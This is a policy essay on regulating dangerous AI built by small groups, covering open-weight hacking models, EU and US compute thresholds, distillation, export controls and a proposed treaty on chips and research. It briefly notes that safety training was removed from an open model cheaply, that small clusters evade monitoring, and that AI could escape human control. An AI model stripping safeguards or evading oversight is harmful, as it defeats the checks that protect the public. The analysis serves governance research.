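CAISI found GLM-5.2, the leading open model for hacking in June, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. The lag counts against some people's view that restricting the best closed models is now pointless. Uren (2026) argued for that view in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which discusses Mythos,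 a closed Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills.

How much a four-month lead helps defenders depends on how fast fixes reach users. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the code before they send out the update, and the fix reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six successive releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Defenders who use the lead to find and fix hundreds of flaws may therefore also reveal those flaws to attackers before users are protected, unless they shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

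### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A company that trains an open model has one chance, before release, to influence everyone who will download it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot used that chance in October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that its release would not advance what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the restricted version scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted version.

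The effect looks larger by some measures than by others. The released model fails twice as often as the unrestricted one, 19% of the time instead of 9.5%. If an attack required five such tasks in a row, and the tasks were independent, the unrestricted model would succeed 61% of the time and the released one 35%. But the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3, and Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Kimi's score rose by about four points a week between the announcement of K3 in mid-July and the release of K3.1 Pro. At that pace, the cut amounts to a little over two weeks of progress, or somewhat more if the last few points are the hardest to gain.

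It isn't surprising that the model kept most of its ability, since finding a way to exploit a program takes much the same skills as finding and fixing its bugs, and Moonshot was trying to make the model as good as possible at programming. Leaving out material about attacks can remove knowledge of particular techniques, but a strong programmer can work many of those out. The same approach might work better in a field where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge. A determined group could still put the material back through cheap further training.

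Other companies' open models weaken the effect further, since one developer's restraint lowers what small users can do only if the other leading open developers show similar restraint. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who wanted the stronger tool could download that one instead. In August, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, but by October Epoch AI was listing the model as open-weight.

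A regulator could identify every developer of these open models, which is much easier than finding all their users. But most of the leading developers are Chinese, so American or European officials have limited influence over how they train their models. On 3 December, a small group using only American open models would have been 177 days behind the best closed model, compared with 93 days for a group using any open model.

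## What current laws cover and leave out

Moonshot weakened its own model voluntarily. Laws in Europe and a few American states now require large developers to assess the dangers of their models, and which models are covered depends mainly on training compute. The United States has no federal law of this kind, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled. That could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

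### Who has to do what

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but that achieves little once people have downloaded the parameters.

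The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if test results, the number of users or similar evidence suggest that it is as capable as models above the threshold. This power is the Act's best chance of covering a small but dangerous model. But officials would first have to learn that the model exists, and the Act normally wouldn't apply to a group that trained one only for its own use.

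California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speeds and prices used earlier, a run of that size would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months and cost about $210 million. All covered developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

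New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended to be close to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed with SB 315 in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups the three as transparency legislation. Developers have to disclose their safety practices, but no official decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

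| Law | Compute threshold | Test of company size | Incident reports | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | None | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | January 2027 |

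### Models made from other models

A small group is more likely to adapt a large model than to train one from scratch, so it matters whether legal duties pass to whoever adapts it. In Europe they rarely do. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3 model, that would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 125 years on eight H100s. Researchers trained away Llama 2 Chat's safety features with one chip and $200.

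SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning together, so a fine-tuned copy of a very large model is also above the threshold. But the law's duties fall only on developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, that much compute. A group that downloads a finished model has not used that much, so the duties do not apply to it.

Distillation also falls far below the thresholds. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes synthetic data generation in training compute, so the compute used to generate a teacher model's answers counts towards the student's total, but the preamble doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher. Generating 10 billion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter teacher takes about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes about 2 × 10²¹. The total of 10²² FLOP is a thousandth of the European threshold,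 and eight H100s could supply it in about five weeks for about $20,000.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model, but only if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. A small group would not spend that much, though a company copying a rival might.

There are good reasons not to attach legal duties to every copy of a model. Thousands of businesses and universities adapt open models for harmless purposes, and most know much less about a model's dangers than the company that trained it. The original developer can also test the model once for everyone. Relying on the developer works only if the law requires it to run those tests, and if the tests account for what others could do to the model after release.

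### Three small groups under these laws

A group that discovered a brain-like method of the kind Byrnes expects and used it to train a system with 6 × 10²² FLOP would not have to report to anyone before, during or after training. The Commission's guidelines use about 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so even the Act's lightest duties probably wouldn't apply. The system is also more than a thousand times too small to fall under California's law.

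Officials might not learn of a new method even if a large developer discovered it. SB 53 requires risk summaries about a developer's frontier models, and a cheap experiment does not produce a frontier model. The developer could choose to tell officials about the method, but the law does not clearly require it to.

Some years from now, a second group might use better methods and 10²³ FLOP to match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. European law required the original developer to assess its model's dangers. The second group would at most have to document its model and publish a summary of the training data, and only if it offered the model in Europe. The European Commission could designate the second model as a systemic risk, but probably only after it was released and officials noticed it.

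A third group downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Any legal duty falls on the company that trained the model, before and at release. But some important open models fall below the laws' compute thresholds. The biggest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above Europe's threshold but below California's. Kimi K2.5 is below both if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is right.

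If the third group steals an unreleased model instead, the developer's security matters most. California requires its larger developers to explain how they protect unreleased parameters, but they have to report a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Europe's Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, provides for a first report within five days of a serious security breach, such as the theft of parameters. Such an early report would give officials a much better chance of warning others before anyone used the stolen model.

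| Example | Duties of the small group | Duties of a large developer | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent invention, 6 × 10²² FLOP | None specific to AI | None | Never |
| Cheap replication, 10²³ FLOP | Basic documentation in Europe | None for the copy | At release |
| Reuse of an open-weight model | None in practice | Testing or disclosure, if the original run was large enough | Up to and at release |
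| Reuse of a stolen model | None specific to AI | Security measures and, under the European code, a report | Before and soon after the theft |

Ordinary criminal law applies to all three groups if they attack someone. It may deter some people, but it doesn't give officials any warning that a dangerous system exists.

### California's first year

SB 53 is the oldest of the three state laws, so it is the best early evidence of how they work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law's purpose as gathering evidence. Governments risk entrenching bad policies if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies the power to check the companies' claims.

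A year after the law passed, Singer and his colleagues still treat basic questions as unsettled: which companies such policies should cover, how detailed the companies' safety plans should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. California has a channel for receiving these reports, but they think the state still has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and that it needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models.

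They also want California to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. That would also help with the risk from small-scale systems, because automated research inside a large developer is one of the more likely sources of methods that need little compute. One member of the report's writing group now works for Anthropic, which the law covers, and another works for the California office that receives the incident reports.

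### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. For a threshold that covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, its median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

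A regulator with a few dozen experts could examine 15 models a year properly, but not 100. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a threshold that covers more and more companies draws officials away from the most worrying systems and burdens firms that pose little danger. The European Commission can change Europe's threshold itself. In California, a state department reviews the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

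The argument for a fixed threshold is that some dangers, such as help with making a pathogen, don't shrink when larger models appear. Suppose a moving threshold is set at a tenth of the largest training run, and that run grows from today's 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²⁸. The threshold rises from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, so the rules no longer cover new models trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though better methods make them more capable than models trained with the same compute today. A moving threshold therefore releases developers from their duties as dangerous capabilities come to need less compute.

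Neither kind reaches a small group. To keep covering the same capability, a compute threshold would have to fall as methods improve. If it fell threefold a year, it would drop in about four years from 10²⁵ FLOP to what eight H100s can do in one year. The regulator would then have to track nearly everyone who owned an eight-H100 server. The threshold would cover the dangerous models, but officials could hardly enforce it, and trying would create the privacy problems that led Sastry and colleagues to leave consumer hardware alone.

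### Rules for companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies instead of models. Their sample wording imposes duties on anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous overnight if the bank's procedures fail. A drug, by contrast, stays the same after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve it once.

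The best argument for regulating companies rather than models is that some dangers aren't properties of any model. A foreign adversary might steal a powerful but poorly guarded algorithmic secret from a developer and use it to build its own models. A rule about models would not cover the secret, but a rule about the company could require it to vet staff and protect its research. If the secret were a method that needed little compute, actors smaller than a state could steal and use it too. Company-based rules are therefore more useful than compute thresholds against independent invention, provided the invention happens inside a covered company.

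In automated research, a model above the threshold might discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model with much less compute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the duties that applied to the first model also apply to the new one. That decision is harder if people and smaller models also contributed, or if the new model then finds another design. Under a company-based rule, officials wouldn't need to trace how each model was developed as long as the work stayed in the company.

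The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts convened by the governor, suggests that general tests of a developer's size suit the AI industry poorly, since a company with few employees can build an important model. It favors training compute as a starting point for deciding what a law should cover, ideally combined with other measures.

A developer could do a lot of training while staying under a spending test. At $3 an hour for an H100, $1 billion would pay for nearly fifty training runs at Europe's threshold, or almost five at California's. Under SB 53's revenue test, a company with billions of dollars from investors but nothing on sale could train a very large model and have only the lighter duties. This is a concern if developers keep their best systems for internal research, as many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected.

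Ball and Ramakrishnan see exempting small companies as an advantage, because it spares start-ups the cost of compliance and lets officials spend their limited time on the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They also suggest combining a compute test with duties that cover the whole company. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which such rules would cover.

A legal test based directly on what a model can do would avoid both proxies. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that nobody agrees on how to measure the relevant dangers, and that such a test would reward developers for not checking their models for dangerous skills, since a company that never checked would never find one it had to report.

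### Compute spent on thinking

Training thresholds work best if training compute largely determines what a model can do. That became less true in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The compute it uses to answer doesn't count as training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, an earlier bill proposed in California that year.

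The reward-based training behind such models counts toward the compute thresholds in both Europe and California. In mid-2025, industry observers estimated that training after the first, text-prediction stage took 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, up from roughly 1% before. But eight H100s running an existing model for a year could use up to 10²³ FLOP on reasoning, none of which would count toward any threshold. The thresholds also apply to each model separately, even if a developer has hundreds of small ones working together on one task.

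Adding the compute used to run a model would make the measure worse. A chatbot with a billion users would quickly pass any threshold, while a single copy planning an attack would not, so the number would mostly identify popular products. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the same problem with models that keep learning after release, whose training and use are hard to separate.

Large developers can still pay for far more model reasoning than small groups can. The bigger problem for regulators is that testers may underestimate what a released model can do if they run it with less reasoning time than a patient attacker would.

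### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

In June 2026, Amodei proposed that a qualified third party should test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block a model's release. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that developers also had to meet a second criterion to be covered, such as generating more than $500 million from AI.

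Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill, which Politico published in October. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied on X that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

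People who wanted stronger rules disliked the draft too. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, who answered that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wanted. Anthropic then agreed to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

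The argument resumed on 30 November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for federal legislation, including risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the speed of development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits the same day. Sacks responded that 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of what the leading models use. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, his main objection is that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, so the rules might protect the companies that asked for them.

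Sacks is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is far from the frontier. A run of that size costs about $21 million at the rental price used earlier, compared with $2.1 billion for 10²⁷. If the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, the smaller run will cost about $1.5 million in ten years, and many start-ups could then afford it. Adding a revenue test would address much of his objection, because it would exempt a start-up with few sales however much compute it used.

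Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP would leave many of the models that small groups download outside the rules, because those models are well below the frontier. The largest Llama 3 model would be exempt, as Kimi K2.5 already is at 10²⁵. Sacks's objection omits this drawback. Lawmakers worried about reuse could set a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can correct a closed model after release but can't take back an open one. This would put more of the burden on companies that give their models away, including some of the smaller rivals Sacks wants to protect.

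The dispute is about medium-sized companies and makes no difference to a group with eight H100s, which would need a century of training to reach even the lower threshold. An independent developer who only adapts existing models would also use far less compute than the threshold.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes principles from Amodei that would leave states free in most areas to go further than federal law, and would keep AI companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI rule. This liability doesn't depend on a FLOP count, so it could make a company of any size think harder before it publishes a model. It would do much less to deter a group that has no money to lose or intends the harm.

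## Proposals that reach beyond large developers

Current laws barely affect a group with eight chips. A government could extend the law to such groups, slow the large developers they learn from, or prepare for some small groups to succeed in building advanced AI. Researchers have argued for each of these options, and they disagree mostly about which danger will come first.

### Slowing only the largest developers

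*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that regulating small groups can wait. danielms thinks the biggest danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it, and that only the largest developers are close to building it. On this view, open-weight models aren't capable enough to start the process, and the companies that use them lack the compute for the necessary research. danielms therefore wants the law to stop frontier development first, which wouldn't require a ban on open models or data centres. danielms discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models.

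In the formal models of self-improvement, a group working alone with about a thousandth of a large developer's resources would need between a decade and several centuries to double the efficiency of its methods once, which supports the point about compute.

A government could also slow large developers without stopping them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log everything its chips do and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much of its compute goes to making AI more capable. An outside auditor would check the figures. In its example, the share spent on capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from about a fifth to 51%. Small groups would then have fewer new methods to copy. But some of those customers use AI to look for better methods, so the scheme could speed up outsiders' research while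 slowing the developer's.

Dean and Larsen think a basic version of this accounting would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. For a developer with 10,000 H100s, 6% is 600 chips, enough for about 125 training runs a year at 6 × 10²² FLOP each, the middle estimate for training a brain-like system. So the accounting could slow research that depends on large experiments, but it would reveal little about a search for a method that doesn't need them.

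Other companies would also catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would draw level in around six months. danielms could reply that the law should apply to whoever reaches the frontier next, and that few companies can. That is a good answer for self-improvement in large data centres, but it doesn't address attackers who already use open models. Leaving small groups for later is reasonable only if a method that needs little compute is further away than automated research at a large developer.

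### Using the lead to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, expects dangerous capabilities to reach small groups whatever governments do. She argues that rules about the frontier stay practical because few companies can afford the largest systems, but rules about a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox, get harder to enforce every year as the capability gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

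Toner would rather make good use of the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when the capability is widely available:

buffer = notice before the capability appears + lag before it spreads

If tests warned of a capability a year before the first closed model had it, and open models had it four months after that model, defenders would have sixteen months to prepare. Better forecasting would lengthen the warning period, and delaying open releases would lengthen the gap between closed and open models. Toner supports both, but opposes trying to block a capability's spread indefinitely.

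Her examples of what to do in that time include helping operators of power grids and other infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar case, and presents adaptation as a complement to restricting what AI can do. Much of this work would be useful wherever the threat came from. A stockpile of masks helps against a pathogen from any source, including one designed by a small group using a previously unknown method.

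However, the sixteen-month buffer may be too short to replace old software in hospitals and water companies, and attackers might find a way to make models they already have much more capable. Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and nearly impossible to defend against. Toner concedes that fast progress could overwhelm her strategy and says she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control.

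Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more hopeful about loss of control. It estimates that closed models are about six months ahead, and suggests that if they are safe and an open model isn't, they will have that long to warn people and help them prepare. But it acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people give it, so the closed models may not be safe either. The argument also assumes that the dangerous system is a weaker relative of a model people have already studied. A system invented independently would not give defenders that warning or time to prepare.

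### Controlling the release of dangerous models

Governments could lengthen the lag by keeping dangerous parameters from spreading. The United States has already tried to restrict access to closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for all its customers.

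The order shows that a government can cut off a closed model very quickly, but customers who used the models for defence also lost access. Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can work only if they apply before publication or restrict something that users still need afterwards, such as chips.

Many people use open models for good reasons. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. A closed model in a distant data centre would be a poor substitute for either. These models are probably far less capable than any that would worry a regulator. A general ban on open models would still cover them, whereas a rule that applied only to dangerous capabilities found in testing could leave them alone.

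Companies have a commercial interest in whether open-weight models are restricted. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while companies with closed models compete against open ones. Masnick (2026) reports that Nvidia organised an open letter in July against limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it only after people noticed they were missing, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. According to Mozilla, Washington considered a ban and decided against it.

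Another objection is that users who lose access will go somewhere harder to monitor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the aftermath of the 2022 US chip export restrictions as some evidence of this. Most countries can't train or host frontier models, so their researchers and companies depend on what others provide. The paper recommends combining restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services. That would keep more ordinary users where auditors can see them, but the small share of users who are determined to avoid oversight, and who pose much of the danger, would still leave. American restrictions also wouldn't stop them from using Chinese open models.

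### A treaty that covers seventeen chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to control both compute and research. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. At the rental price used earlier, runs of those sizes cost about $2 million and $21,000. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

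Scher and colleagues propose giving each country 120 days to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared, monitored facility. They chose that size because few individuals own so much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The two-year estimate assumes fast 8-bit arithmetic. At the slower speed used earlier, the same chips would take five years.

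Like any fixed threshold, the limit of 16 chips would protect less as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall below two chips after two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues don't want inspectors to end up monitoring home computers, so they conclude that the treaty must also restrict research into more efficient general-purpose AI. They add that it might have to cover other approaches too, including brain-inspired AI.

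The treaty would thus cover independent invention, at least in principle. A brain-like system that took 6 × 10²² FLOP to train would need approval, and inspectors could approve only methods on an official list. If training took only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the lowest estimate, the run would not need approval, and only the ban on research would prohibit it.

Enforcing that ban is the weakest part of the plan. About half of the inventions in Barnett's study needed no more than eight H100s, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable". According to the treaty proposal, data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, the difficulty at 1,000 chips is uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 are expected to be quite difficult to find.

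Scher replies that most people obey the law. If governments made such research a crime, investors would leave, and he guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress is proportional to effort, a year's progress would take 10 to 100 years. If it scales with the square root of effort, because smaller fields duplicate less work, it would take roughly 3 to 10 years. Even the shortest delay would be valuable. But Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it covers only total effort, while the few people who carried on might be the most determined.

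Scher also points out that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need enough chips for someone to notice. This is a good argument about improvements to language models, but it doesn't apply to a method whose final version is small. He expects rogue academics to make progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new paradigm, and finding one is the case that matters for independent invention. AI systems that can do research would make detection even harder, since people can copy them easily and run the smaller ones on consumer hardware.

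Better chips could eventually help with monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty most needs, such as meters on the chip that count operations, are the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years before enough chips have them. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a task that now takes 10,000 H100s would take about 24 after five and a half years and two after eight. Unless research slowed, dangerous runs would therefore become too small to monitor at about the time the monitoring was ready.

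### Losses that governments could not reverse

Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) therefore lists fifteen developments that could make one impossible in the meantime, and rates how easily governments could undo each. The ratings are his own judgement and are not based on measurements.

| Reversibility | Developments |
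|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and models that gain ability by running longer; the development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can operate without people |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new chip production; training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
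| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

The developments in the top row all involve software or knowledge that people can copy, and together they cover all three routes to a small-scale system. Algorithmic progress makes replication cheap, a new paradigm would be an independent invention, and a released model is available for reuse. The political problems are easier to reverse, since a government can change its policy on inspections but can't remove knowledge that researchers already have.

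Barnett considers developing a dangerous model nearly irreversible, even if the developer never releases it. Training leaves many copies on different machines. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival country. Governments would then have to monitor every cluster that could run the model, not just those that could train it.

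In the short term, he recommends measures much less strict than a halt. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, encourage small users to rent compute rather than buy it, and require developers to report new capabilities. These measures would also help with several of the other strategies. He argues for acting early because nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. That is probably true, but it also means governments could pay for these measures for years without knowing whether it was already too late.

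### Whether restrictions push researchers towards cheaper methods

Restricting large models could make the small-scale problem worse. If the law forbids a researcher to train a large model, a method that needs little compute becomes much more attractive. Under a cap on compute alone, a company that found such a method could sell the result legally while its rivals' larger models stayed illegal. Inspectors would also no longer be able to see the work of a researcher who switched to such methods.

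Public campaigns could have the same effect without any new law. A campaign that presents large language models as the danger gives students, investors and politicians a reason to support AI that looks different. A small, efficient system inspired by the brain may seem like the responsible choice, especially to people who dislike how much electricity data centres use. If Byrnes is right about which kind of AI is dangerous, campaigners would send money and talent towards it.

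Scher and colleagues warn that a treaty against machine learning alone might encourage researchers to develop new paradigms outside its definitions, so their draft treaty forbids superintelligence "by any means". Campaigners could likewise oppose superintelligence itself rather than one way of building it. A ban this broad removes the legal incentive to switch paradigms, but it doesn't make a switch easier to detect.

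Restriction also slows the search for a compute-light method, because researchers use large models to look for one. As a rough comparison of the two effects, suppose 20 researchers work on language models for every one working on a brain-like method, which is ten years away at the current pace. If a restriction leads 5% of the language-model researchers to switch, the number working on the brain-like method doubles. If progress is proportional to their output, the search then takes five years.

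Without the restriction, nobody switches, but everyone gets better AI assistants. If those assistants triple each researcher's output, the search takes three years and four months, so the restriction delays the discovery even though it leads some researchers to switch. If 20% of the researchers switch under the restriction instead, the number working on the search grows fivefold and it takes two years, so the restriction brings the discovery forward.

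The result therefore depends on whether displacement would speed up the search more than better AI would have. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers would switch. Five per cent may be too high, since expertise in training huge models has limited use for understanding the cortex, and investors might leave the field altogether. On the other hand, AI already helps with research, and a restriction would take away only further improvements. The recent mathematical proofs suggest that those improvements could be very large, which makes it more likely that restriction delays the discovery overall.

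Restricting large language models could be worthwhile even if it hastens a brain-like method, provided that large language models are the more likely danger. Someone who agrees with Byrnes that these models will never become superintelligent would gain little safety from restricting them, and almost any displacement would outweigh that gain. But someone who expects automated research inside large developers to become dangerous within a few years would accept considerable displacement to delay it. The better policy for that person is to restrict large models and also reduce the displacement.

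One way to reduce this risk is to give researchers other work. Scher and colleagues mention the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Paying a few thousand AI researchers to work on safety or medicine would cost far less than searching for them after they had gone elsewhere. Dean and Larsen's plan might displace fewer people than a ban, because developers would still need staff to serve customers.

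### The cost of overseeing small groups

All of these measures get more expensive as they reach smaller groups. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could interview the companies' technical staff, but an independent inventor could come from the much larger group with basic technical knowledge.

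Scher's list of 28 possible ways to verify a research ban includes polygraphs, sting operations, software that monitors employees' computers, and review of controlled research before publication. He says that some of them may turn out to be undesirable, and notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. If ten people out of ten million were doing dangerous research, a screening method that wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would give inspectors about 100,000 innocent suspects and at most ten guilty ones. Review before publication would especially harm open science, because researchers find one another's mistakes by reading and repeating published work.

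A ban on research into efficient general-purpose methods would hurt universities more than companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) observes that researchers without industrial-scale compute can still study efficient methods and smaller models, but may be unable to check claims about frontier systems. The ban would take away much of the research they can still do. It would also leave governments with fewer independent experts to judge whether a developer's safety claims are true.

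Competition would suffer as well. Under the draft treaty, companies could keep running large models they had already trained, while nobody could train a new one to compete with them. Limits on open models would reduce competition further. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects the argument that free models will destroy the investment needed to build better ones. It argues that free substitutes are little threat if customers still pay for the best models, and that if they don't, customers have judged that the best models aren't worth the price. This is a sound reply to a company that wants protection for its profits, but it doesn't address harm to people who aren't customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

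The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* discusses what it has taken to control nuclear weapons, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and small-scale AI has no such bottleneck.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse for freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong reason to oversee large developers but a weaker reason to monitor small ones, since monitoring them would certainly increase surveillance but, with clusters this hard to find, might not improve safety.

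### Preparing for a different kind of AI

Byrnes works on technical safety instead. He wants researchers to figure out how to control a brain-like AI before anyone knows how to build one, so that the inventor has a safe design to follow. This strategy doesn't require finding the inventor or restricting anyone, and a few dozen researchers could do useful work on it.

Nobody can test a safety method on a system that doesn't exist, so researchers have to guess how the future system will learn. If they guess wrong, the method may be useless. But they can study brains and the evidence on how people and animals come to care about others. If the system appears and becomes superintelligent within two years, as Byrnes expects, preparing in advance may be the only way to have enough time.

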